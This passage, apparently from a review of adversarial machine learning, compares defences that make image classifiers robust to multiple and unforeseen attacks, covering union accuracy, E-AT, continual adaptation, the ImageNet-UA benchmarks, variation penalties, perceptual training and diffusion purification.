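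An l1 attacker can change a few values a lot, like someone with a sticker, while an l∞ attacker can change every value slightly, like someone who puts a faint film over the lens. Wu and colleagues' face models are fairly consistent with the idea that robustness to one attack rules out robustness to another, but their road-sign models and the *PBCAT* person detector are not. Listed attacks can therefore conflict, but whether they do has to be measured for each task.

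### Mixtures of listed attacks

Union accuracy does not cover combined attacks, such as a sticker in shadow. To measure how much combining helps the attacker, Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that use a fraction β of the limit for one type and 1 − β of the limit for the other, such as half the allowed rotation with half the allowed noise.

If the model is linear and both types of perturbation are additive noise, mixing them gives an attacker no advantage, because the effect of the mixture is a weighted average of the two effects. The CIFAR-10 network behaved almost like this, since mixing l∞ and l1 noise lowered its accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing l∞ noise with rotations and shifts did more damage, lowering accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

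Physical attackers may do even better, because they don't have to split a budget between attacks. They can cast a shadow across a sign without having to use a smaller sticker.

### The cost of a longer list

MAX and AVG run every attack on every training image, so the computation they need grows in proportion to the length of the list. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) tried to avoid most of this computation by taking a CIFAR-10 network already trained against l∞ noise and fine-tuning it for three epochs, or passes through the training data. Their own method, E-AT, uses only l1 or l∞ in each step and more often chooses whichever the model currently handles worse. The table compares it with other methods, including one that picks a norm at random.

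| Fine-tuning method | l∞ accuracy | l1 accuracy | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (l∞ training only) | 48.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| Random norm | 43.5% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| AVG | 43.3% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| MAX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 44.3% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Eight minutes of E-AT raised union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%, but lowered accuracy against the original l∞ attack by about four points. MAX took almost three times as long to achieve the same result. MSD beat MAX by less than half a point, a much smaller advantage than in Maini and colleagues' experiments, so the choice of objective seems to matter much less when the model is already robust to one norm.

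E-AT can skip l2 attacks in training for a geometric reason. A linear classifier that withstands all changes in the l1 and l∞ balls also withstands every weighted average of those changes, and these averages form the convex hull of the two balls. With an l1 bound of 12 and an l∞ bound of 8/255, the largest l2 ball inside the union of the two has a radius of about 0.22, less than the usual bound of 0.5, while the largest one inside the convex hull has a radius of about 0.61. Networks are not linear, so this is a rule of thumb, but E-AT reached 68.1% accuracy against l2 attacks, about the same as the methods that trained on them.

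This shortcut depends on the geometry of norm balls, so it gives no reason to think that training on two physical attacks will cover a third. For longer lists, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) warns that the computational overhead becomes significant.

More recent methods have improved union accuracy by small amounts. *S2O* (2026) adds a weight penalty to the training framework of Jiang and Singh's *RAMP* (2024), and claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of bounds. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable combination of specialised sub-networks. Its union accuracy over the three norms was 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. MSD, published seven years earlier, scored 15.21% and 35.84% in the same tests.

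Models are harder to defend when the list includes attacks that aren't bounded by an lp norm. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial transformations and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but every model did worse than random guessing in the worst case. Random guessing is a low bar, since a classifier that gives every image the same label meets it under any attack. The result depends on how strong the strongest attacks in the test were, so it doesn't rule out useful robustness to milder ones.

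### Lists of physical transformations

A list of physical attacks needs separate entries for changes in viewpoint. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) rotated, scaled and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the resulting images were within the usual lp bounds of their originals.

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021), in *Beyond Lp Norms*, compiled a list of 24 simulated transformations in five groups:

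- eight geometric changes, such as rotation and perspective;
- six kinds of random noise;
- five kinds of blurring;
- two changes to brightness or contrast;
- snow, clouds and fog.

Each transformation has only a few settings, such as the angle of a rotation, but the loss varies so irregularly with them that gradient attacks rarely succeed. The researchers therefore tried k random settings for each image and kept the one on which the model did worst, with k = 50 in the tests.

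Training this way would be slow, because the model has to classify k versions of every image. But on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training with a single random setting gave about the same robustness as training with the worst of ten, with a sixth of the computation. To cover the whole list, the researchers picked one transformation at random for each image in every training step. On the full ImageNet, this raised a network's average accuracy over the 24 attacks from 21.4% to 50.0%, without lowering its accuracy on unaltered images. Training on all the transformations together made the network almost as robust to each one as training on that one alone.

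The improvement is real, but the 50.0% is an average over the 24 attacks. Against an attacker who chooses the worst of them for each image, accuracy (the union accuracy) could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The undefended network was also trained without any of the random crops and flips usual on ImageNet, so the gain over an ordinary model would probably be smaller.

Fifty random tries are also a weak search. If 1% of the settings fool the model on a given image, fifty tries will find one only about 40% of the time. Someone who rehearses an attack in simulation can try thousands of settings.

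This list is better suited to defending against an attacker who tilts a sign or waits for fog than against one who prints an adversarial pattern, because nothing on it contains a pattern designed to mislead the model. One entry blanks out random blocks of the image, but Rao and colleagues' results with random patches suggest that this would not prepare a model for stickers.

Some conditions are difficult to program by hand. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), by Robey, Hassani and Pappas, replaces the formula for a transformation with a model of natural variation, which takes an image and a setting and returns the same scene under different conditions. A programmer can write this model, or a network can learn it from data. If G is the model and ν its setting, training solves

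min over θ of E [ max over ν of L(θ, G(x, ν), y) ]

The training procedure searches for the snow or haze that the classifier handles worst, as PGD searches for the worst noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the work, describes tests on images of digits and road signs with changes in lighting, haze, snow and contrast. Networks trained this way significantly outperformed both ordinary networks and networks trained against norm-bounded perturbations.

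A defender who learns the variation from data does not need to write a formula for snow, but someone still has to collect pictures of it. The defender can add a condition to training only after seeing examples of it.

### Adding attacks as they appear

Any list will be incomplete, as the lens stickers of 2019 showed. Dai and Xiang (2024), in *Position*, argue that a defence should therefore include a way to adapt quickly to new attacks. Dai and colleagues turn this into an exact requirement. Let K(t) be the set of attacks the defender knows at time t, and let Δt be a grace period. The model's union loss over K(t) must not exceed

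- δ_unknown, while the defender has known some attack for less than Δt;
- the lower limit δ_known, at all other times.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 began with a model trained against l2 attacks. The defender then learned of three more attacks, one at a time: StAdv, which warps the image slightly, then l∞ noise, then ReColor, which shifts the image's colours. After each discovery, the researchers fine-tuned the model for ten epochs.

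Training on only the newest attack made the model less robust to earlier ones. Fine-tuning on StAdv raised accuracy against it from 2.08% to 54.5%, but lowered accuracy against l2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.45%. Fine-tuning next on l∞ attacks reduced StAdv accuracy to 11.17%, and then fine-tuning on ReColor reduced it to 3.93%. After these three updates, union accuracy over the four attacks was 2.49%, only slightly above the initial 1.24%.

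A defender can prevent most of this by still training on the old attacks. MAX runs every known attack on each image. Sampling, which generalises Croce and Hein's method, uses one attack per batch and picks attacks with high error rates more often. The table shows the results after all three additions.

| Fine-tuning method | l2 | StAdv | l∞ | ReColor | Union | Hours for each addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
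| Newest attack only | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.6% | 69.03% | 2.49% | 2.78, 1.57, 3.11 |
| MAX | 66.21% | 57.53% | 37.77% | 69.32% | 36.02% | 4.00, 5.62, 8.45 |
| Sampling | 68.76% | 44.81% | 36.02% | 68.05% | 29.44% | 2.40, 2.27, 2.34 |
| Sampling with a penalty | 68.14% | 58.5% | 36.39% | 72.35% | 34.92% | 3.47, 2.87, 3.35 |

With MAX, each addition takes longer than the last. If this continues, the total time needed to build a list grows roughly with the square of its length. With sampling, the time per addition stays about the same, but the model sees each attack less often as the list grows.

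The penalty in the last row is called adversarial l2 regularization. It applies to the model's logits, the scores it computes for each class before choosing one. If h(x) is the list of logits for x, training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the average of

max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

where x′ ranges over the altered versions of x that the current attack allows. Dai and colleagues prove that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the logits, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. A model whose logits hardly move should therefore lose less when the attack changes. An earlier technique, variation regularization, instead penalises the distance between two altered versions.

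The penalty nearly doubled initial training time, from 8.68 to 17.17 hours. Including initial training, the regularized model took 26.86 hours, almost exactly as long as the MAX sequence without a penalty, and its union accuracy was about a point lower. Its advantage is that most of the training happens before any new attack appears, so the last update took 3.35 hours instead of 8.45.

Retraining from scratch on all four attacks with MAX gave a slightly higher union accuracy of 37.44%, but took 61.09 hours. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, retraining did better than fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is quicker but can leave the model somewhat less robust.

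### The score on a longer list

Adding an attack to the list can never raise a given model's union accuracy, and usually lowers it. After the first update, the regularized model's union accuracy over the two known attacks was 55.83%. It fell to 35.68% after l∞ noise was added to the list, even though accuracy against l2 attacks rose by almost nine points. The low score was due to the l∞ attack alone, against which the updated model was only 36.59% accurate.

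If attackers can alter only the physical scene, a defender could reasonably leave l∞ noise out of the score and report a much higher figure for the same model. The defender might still train on l∞ noise, because doing so made the person detector more resistant to clothing attacks. Dai and colleagues' list includes no stickers, patches or clothes, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a model would withstand a full list of physical attacks.

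### The time before an update

The grace period starts when the defender discovers the attack, but an attacker may have been using it for months by then. Suppose a new sticker works on a model of car for 60 days before the manufacturer notices, and the manufacturer then takes another 30 days to simulate the attack, test an update and install it. Fine-tuning in 3 hours instead of retraining in 61 hours shortens those 90 days by less than two and a half days.

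In the meantime, the cars rely on whatever robustness the old model happens to have against the new attack. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the initial model, trained only on l2 attacks, was 48.23% accurate against StAdv with the penalty and 2.08% without it. In a separate run with the penalty at half strength, accuracy was only 17.44%. A defender has to choose that strength before knowing what the next attack will be.

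## Robustness to attacks left out of training

A defender can estimate how well a model will withstand new attacks by keeping some known attacks out of training and testing on them. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) illustrate why this matters with the example of online advertisers, who alter pixels in their ads to defeat ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads.

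An attack is unforeseen if the defender did not use it in building the defence. Let 𝒜 be a distribution over such attacks, and let S_A(x) be the perturbation set that attack A allows for image x. The unforeseen robustness of a classifier f is

E over (x, y) and A of [ min over x′ ∈ S_A(x) of 1(f(x′) = y) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 when the label is correct and 0 otherwise. The attacker finds the worst image that one type of attack allows, but chance decides which type that is. In union accuracy, by contrast, the attacker also chooses the type. If a model is 60% accurate under seven attacks and 0% accurate under an eighth, its unforeseen robustness over the eight is 52.5% and its union accuracy is zero.

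Union accuracy, the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under every attack, would be close to zero for any model if it covered every attack that anyone might invent, so we could not use it to tell which of two models is better prepared. Average accuracy across attacks allows that comparison if the tested attacks resemble future ones.

### Transfer between five types of attack

The same group's earlier study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained each network on 100 ImageNet classes against one type of attack at one strength. It then tested every network against 32 attacks, which covered five types at six or seven strengths each: l∞, l2 and l1 noise, elastic warping and a JPEG attack. Elastic warping moves pixels by small distances that vary smoothly across the image. JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a sum of wave patterns,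 and the JPEG attack changes the weight of each pattern by a limited amount.

Training against strong warping made networks more accurate under strong warping but less accurate under all four other types of attack. Training against one attack can therefore reduce robustness to others. Compared with l∞ training, training against l2 noise gave slightly lower accuracy under l∞ attacks but higher accuracy under everything else.

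The results of such comparisons depend on the range of attack strengths tested. Kang and colleagues show an l2-trained network that seems to resist mild warping but fails against strong warping. Testing only mild warping would have suggested that robustness had transferred.

### Scores in the first ImageNet-UA

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, by adding three attacks to these five. Fog and Snow render weather whose details the attacker optimises, such as the brightness of the snowflakes, and Gabor covers the image with striped noise. The researchers trained 48 models, each against one of the eight attacks at one strength. Under the benchmark's rules, defenders may train on l∞ and l2, while l1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor are reserved for testing.

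Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each model with specialists. For attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy achieved by any specialist, meaning a model trained on that attack. A score of 100 means that the model matches the specialists, not that it is 100% accurate. The specialists averaged 59.4% under JPEG and 74.9% under Fog, so a score of 50 corresponds to an average accuracy of 29.7% under JPEG and 37.5% under Fog.

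The next table gives results for norm-trained models. The l2 bounds are in brightness levels, so 2,400 is about 9.4 on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | l∞ score | l2 score | Mean score on the six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| l∞, 1 level | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| l∞, 2 levels | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| l∞, 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
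| l∞, 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| l∞, 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| l∞, 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| l2, 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| l2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| l2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| l∞ and l2, 16 levels and 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Training against l∞ noise of a single level more than doubled the mean score on the withheld attacks and lowered ordinary accuracy by half a point. This is some of the best evidence that robustness within a norm ball can serve as a proxy for robustness outside it.

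In the same table, l∞ robustness becomes a poor proxy for robustness to the withheld attacks as the training bound grows. Going from 4 to 32 levels raised the l∞ score by 16 points but lowered the withheld score by more than 10. A researcher who looked only at l∞ robustness would have chosen the 16-level model, which did about as well on the withheld attacks as the 2-level model but was 11 points less accurate on unaltered images. Kang and colleagues suggest that training at large bounds fits a model to l∞ noise and makes it worse at everything else. Lower accuracy on unaltered images can't fully explain the drop in the withheld score, because an l2 model with a bound of 4,800 was only 68.3% accurate on those images and still scored 50.5.

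At small bounds, l2 and l∞ models with similar ordinary accuracy also have similar withheld scores. The l2 model with a bound of 600 lies between the 2-level and 4-level l∞ models on both measures. At larger bounds, l2 training keeps improving the withheld score, while l∞ training does not.

Training on both norms took twice the computation of l2 training but raised the best mean only from 50.7 to 50.9. The l2 model already had an l∞ score of 79.6, so adding l∞ training could help only a little.

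These results may overstate robustness to a determined attacker. The attacks aimed at a random wrong label, which is harder than causing any wrong label, and one of the six withheld attacks, l1 noise, is itself norm-bounded. Fog is a useful check because it is so unlike pixel noise, and it was the only attack against which l2 training did not substantially improve robustness. Models trained on Fog resisted it well, so the problem was not that Fog hides the object.

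Some training methods that use no attacks also helped. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of each training image, raised a network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its ordinary accuracy. Training on about a billion images raised another network's score from 13.4 to 19.0.

### The 2023 version

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in 2023 under the same title. They wrote 19 attacks, 18 of them new by their count, and reserved eight for testing. Developers may use the other 11, including Fog, to tune their defences. The eight test attacks are JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel. Wood overlays rings like wood grain, Glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and Pixel makes parts of the image blocky.

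All the attacks have the same form:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here δ is a list of settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and PGD searches for the worst settings. The norm ball still applies, but it limits these settings instead of the change to each pixel.

The attacks mostly leave the content recognisable. In a multiple-choice test, people identified 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. The Glitch attack was the exception, at 80.2%.

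The new score is the unweighted average of a model's accuracies under the eight attacks at medium strength, on the full ImageNet. In the table, l∞ accuracy is accuracy under PGD with a bound of 4 levels. The last column gives the model's lowest accuracy across the eight attacks, which is an upper limit on its union accuracy.

| Model | Unaltered | l∞ accuracy | Average over eight attacks | Worst single attack |
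|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, l∞ training (8 levels) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, l2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base, l∞ training (4 levels) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, l∞ training (4 levels) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
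| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

Norm-bounded training again helped each architecture but reduced its ordinary accuracy. On ResNet-50 the drop was 20 points or more. A normally trained ConvNeXt of the same size as the l∞-trained one averaged 9.7%. Training with l∞ more than doubled that average and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 8 points.

Newer designs with no robustness to l∞ noise also did well. ConvNeXt-V2-large beat both ResNets trained on lp-bounded perturbations, although PGD reduced its accuracy to 0% within the l∞ ball. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that unforeseen robustness is correlated with lp robustness but distinct from it. Most of the models are very weak against at least one of the eight attacks, so an attacker who could choose among them would succeed almost every time.

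### How one attack can change the ranking

Both versions of the benchmark recommend l2 training over l∞ training as a baseline. In the 2023 results for ResNet-50, the advantage of l2 training comes entirely from the JPEG attack. The l2-trained network was 39.7% accurate under that attack and the l∞-trained network 6.9%, while over the other seven attacks they averaged 10.2% and 10.4%. This is probably because the transform JPEG uses to convert pixels into wave patterns roughly preserves straight-line distance. A small change to the wave patterns is therefore also a small l2 change to the pixels, but its largest effect on any one pixel can be much bigger.

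An independent study, *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (Azizmalayeri and Rohban, 2021), supports this reading. It tested models on 100 ImageNet classes against eight unseen attacks, not counting JPEG because one of the models had trained on it. The l∞-trained network scored slightly higher than the l2-trained one, 34.2% to 33.4%. Including the JPEG results would put the l2-trained network ahead, 34.9% to 31.3%. On CIFAR-10, however, l2 training leads by over four points even without JPEG, so JPEG does not explain every result that favours l2 training.

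The choice of norm depends on the attacks a defender expects. A defender worried about stickers has no particular reason to care about JPEG attacks, because an attacker on the street cannot adjust a photograph's frequency components. An average over a small set of attacks can hide this dependence.

### DINOv2 and weak attacks

DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled images, has the best average in the table. Kaufmann and colleagues report its l∞ accuracy as 27.7% and its average as 27.2% in an introductory table, but as 15.3% and 27.7% in the main table. The main table is right, because its eight scores average 27.7% and an appendix repeats the 15.3%.

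That 15.3% is probably an artefact of a weak attack. Under PGD, DINOv2 was 16.7% accurate at a bound of 2 levels and still 14.4% accurate at 8 levels. If the robustness were real, accuracy should fall much faster as the bound quadruples. AutoAttack, a stronger set of standard attacks, reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% at all three bounds tested, but at 4 levels it reduced the l∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

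The eight withheld attacks also search with PGD, so they may overstate DINOv2's robustness in the same way. A fair comparison would need stronger searches over the snow and warping settings, and Kaufmann and colleagues recommend AutoAttack for future work. Until someone runs such a comparison, it is uncertain whether a model without adversarial training ranks first. The ConvNeXt-V2 result is somewhat more reliable, because PGD works on that model, at least in the l∞ ball.

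Other results in the paper support combining norm-bounded training with other methods. On CIFAR-10, l∞ training with a bound of 4 levels averaged 37.3%. Adding PixMix, which blends training images with patterned pictures, raised this to 45.1%, although PixMix alone reached 15.0%. A method that learns to generate noise for several norms at once averaged 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for l∞ training in the same test. This gain is much larger than the one Kang and colleagues got from training on two norms, so their result doesn't show that union training is useless against new attacks. Training with l∞ on a set of generated images a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10 gave a similar average, 51.5%.

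### When robustness should carry over

These experiments measure transfer but don't explain when to expect it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a mathematical condition. The defender trains on a source set S(x) of altered images, and the attacker uses a larger target set T(x) that contains S(x). Write L_S(f) and L_T(f) for the model's average worst-case loss over each set, and L̂_S(f) for the loss measured on the training data. The defender wants a small gap between the loss they can measure and the loss they will face:

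L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)]

The first bracket is the added error from facing a different attack from the one used in training, and the second is the usual error from having limited data. A training method has unforeseen adversarial generalizability if, with high probability, the whole gap stays below a limit that depends only on T and the number of training examples. The limit may be infinite for some T, since no method can withstand unlimited changes.

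To bound the first bracket, Dai and colleagues divide the model into a part h that computes features and a part g that turns them into an answer. They define the variation of the features over a set N as

V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

and prove that

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where σ limits how much g can magnify a difference between features, and ρ does the same for the loss. The worst image in S(x) and the worst image in T(x) both belong to T(x), so their features can't differ by more than the variation allows. Their losses then can't differ by more than ρσ times as much.

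The defender doesn't know T, so they can't compute V(h, T). They can only reduce the variation over S and hope the variation over T falls too. This works if there is an expansion function s, which is an increasing function with s(0) = 0 such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) whatever features the model learns.

For a linear feature, h(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, such a function exists even for stickers. Inside an l∞ ball of radius 8/255, the feature can vary by 2 × (8/255) × Σ|wᵢ|. A sticker that shifts the values under it by up to 0.5 in either direction can make the feature vary by at most 2 × 0.5 × Σ|wᵢ|, about 16 times as much. Making the first quantity tiny would therefore also keep the second fairly small.

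This bound does not always apply to neural networks. Suppose a feature stays at zero until some pixel changes by more than 8 levels and then rises steeply. Its variation over the ball is zero, but a sticker can change it a lot, so no expansion function exists. The MNIST models that Tramèr and Boneh examined had learned similar thresholds. Robustness in a norm ball may therefore carry over to stickers, but the theory does not guarantee it.

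### Penalising variation

Dai and colleagues turn the bound into a training method by adding the source variation to the usual worst-case loss:

min over f of the average of [ max over x′ ∈ S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ · max over x′, x″ ∈ S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

In most of the experiments, h(x) is the list of logits. The table shows each result without and with the penalty. Union accuracy here covers the training attack, l∞ noise of 12 pixel levels, l2 noise of size 1, slight warping (StAdv) and colour shifts (ReColor). ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

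| Images and training attack | Unaltered | Training attack | Training attack or StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 88.5% → 85.2% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 82.8% → 72.9% | 47.5% → 48.8% | 4.4% → 18.6% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| ImageNette, l∞ | 80.6% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 50.8% | 34.3% → 42.4% | 25.7% → 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ | 54.9% → 49.0% | 22.7% → 25.0% | 4.0% → 5.0% | 2.4% → 3.5% |

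The penalty used no examples of warping, yet it improved accuracy against warping in every row. The gain was large on CIFAR-10 and very small on CIFAR-100, and ordinary accuracy always fell, by almost ten points in one case. A similar penalty on logits also greatly improved accuracy against StAdv in Dai and colleagues' 2025 continual-training experiments.

These results separate the norm ball's use in training from its use in evaluation. On CIFAR-10, two l∞-trained models differed by little more than a point in accuracy under the l∞ attack but by ten points in union accuracy, so the l∞ score would not have shown which model was more robust to other attacks.

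To check the theory on networks, the paper measures variation at 315 points during training for each source attack. A straight line with a modest slope bounded the target variation by the source variation, but the sources and targets were all l∞ and l2 balls. The paper acknowledges that the bound can be loose and that it is unclear whether an expansion function exists for neural networks in general.

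### Perceptual training and its replacement

Another option is to train on a set broad enough to include many attacks without naming them. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi do this in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), using a distance called LPIPS. To compute it, one passes two images through a trained network, scales the internal activations of each layer, and measures the straight-line distance between the results:

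d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

where φ(x) is the list of scaled activations. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains the classifier on the worst images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the originals. According to *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, this set closely approximates all the changes that people fail to notice, although Sen and colleagues found that distances computed inside a network fitted their participants' judgements poorly.

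In results compiled by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, a PAT model trained on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 1 was 71.6% accurate on unaltered images. Its union accuracy under l∞, l2, warping and colour attacks was 27.8%, though it had not trained directly on any of them. But the strongest perceptual attack in the original paper reduced its accuracy to 9.8%, even when limited to half the distance allowed in training. Adding the variation penalty raised accuracy under that attack to 30.8% and left union accuracy almost unchanged, at 28.8%.

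These attacks may not have been unforeseen. Dai and colleagues point out that the LPIPS attack was stronger than the others and that its perturbation set contains a large portion of theirs. PAT would then succeed mainly because it trains on a broad set and is tested on parts of it. Training on a broad set is a sensible way to shorten a list of attacks, but this set doesn't cover a clearly visible sticker because it is meant to contain only changes that people overlook.

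The perceptual distance may not even be what makes PAT work. Azizmalayeri and Rohban replaced it with the plain l2 norm and, instead of a fixed bound, subtracted a penalty for size. Their attacker solves

max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂

The new method applies large perturbations to images the model classifies confidently and almost none to images it already misclassifies. The researchers tuned every method to about the same accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the new method averaged 55.4% accuracy under seven unseen attacks, compared with 49.4% for PAT and 47.7% for ordinary l2 training. On the ImageNet subset, it averaged 40.5%, compared with 37.4% for PAT. Adjusting the bound to the model's confidence also raised the accuracy of ordinary l∞ training from 40.8% to 44.5%, which supports the researchers' explanation.

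A norm can therefore be a good training tool even when a norm ball with one fixed radius is not. The new method was still only 1.5% accurate under the strong perceptual attack on CIFAR-10, and no model in the comparison exceeded 18% accuracy under Fog on the ImageNet subset.

### Diffusion purification

In 2022, Nie and colleagues proposed diffusion purification, a defence that doesn't train on any attack. It adds enough random noise to an incoming image to hide a small perturbation. A diffusion model trained to remove noise from images then restores the image before the classifier receives it. Because the defender never specifies an attack, the same procedure applies to any perturbation that the noise can hide.

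A bold sticker is harder to remove this way, because noise weak enough to leave the stop sign recognisable may leave the sticker recognisable too. The method is also difficult to test because the restoration is random and takes many steps, so an attacker can easily compute poor gradients and overestimate the defence. Adaptive attacks that handled these steps more carefully have since found considerably less robustness than the first tests did.

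### Simulated weather and real attackers

The attacks in ImageNet-UA look more physical than pixel noise, but its snow attack sets the brightness of each flake, which an attacker relying on real snow can't do. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested the same distortions with random settings, and the results are very different.

| ResNet-50 | Average accuracy, random settings | Average accuracy, optimised settings |
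|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| l∞ training (8 levels) | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| l2 training | 43.2% | 13.9% |

Norm-bounded training helped against distortions optimised by an attacker but did harm when the distortions were random. A road authority worried about bad weather would be better off with AugMix. In another comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while a gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. The simulated snow is dangerous because the attacker can control it precisely, which isn't possible with real snow.

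Physical attackers fall between these extremes. Someone with a printer can optimise a sticker almost pixel by pixel, whereas someone with a lamp can choose little more than its position and brightness. Many attackers also have to design the attack without access to the model. A small vision transformer was 60.0% accurate under attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues designed on a ResNet-50, compared with 6.5% under attacks designed on the transformer itself.

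The eight withheld attacks also differ from physical attacks in the shape of their changes. None confines its changes to one patch. Elastic warping moves neighbouring parts of an object in different directions, while a turned sign moves as a whole. Snow and Kaleidoscope cover parts of the object with adversarial content, as stickers do, but spread it across the image.

Neither version of the benchmark compares its scores with physical tests, so how well the scores predict resistance to a printed attack is unknown. In Wu and colleagues' simulated attacks, l∞ training helped more on road signs than on faces, which suggests that the answer varies by task. To check directly, researchers could test a few dozen models with known ImageNet-UA scores on photographs taken with the same set of printed stickers, clothes and lens films.

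### What eight withheld attacks can show

One failure against a withheld attack proves that a model isn't robust to every attack, but withstanding them all is much weaker evidence that it is, even if the withheld attacks are treated as a random sample of all attack types. If a share q of attack types could defeat a model, its chance of withstanding all eight withheld attacks would be (1 − q)⁸. That chance stays above 5% until q reaches about 31%, so nearly a third of all attack types might still defeat a model that withstood all eight.

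Small differences in the average mean little for the same reason. DINOv2 leads the l∞-trained ViT-base by 1.9 points on average, but it is ahead on only five of the eight attacks. It is 38 points better under Kaleidoscope and 38 points worse under JPEG, so replacing either attack could easily change which model leads.

The withheld attacks are not a random sample either. Kaufmann and colleagues needed fast attacks that can be optimised with gradients, and chose the eight for diversity and effectiveness, whereas real attackers choose whatever is cheap and works. Publishing the attacks also makes them less unforeseen. The rules forbid training on the eight, but developers can tune on the other 11, two of which, Whirlpool and Klotski, move parts of the image around much as Elastic does. A stricter test would require keeping some attacks secret until the defence is finished, or asking people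 who have never seen the benchmark to invent new ones.
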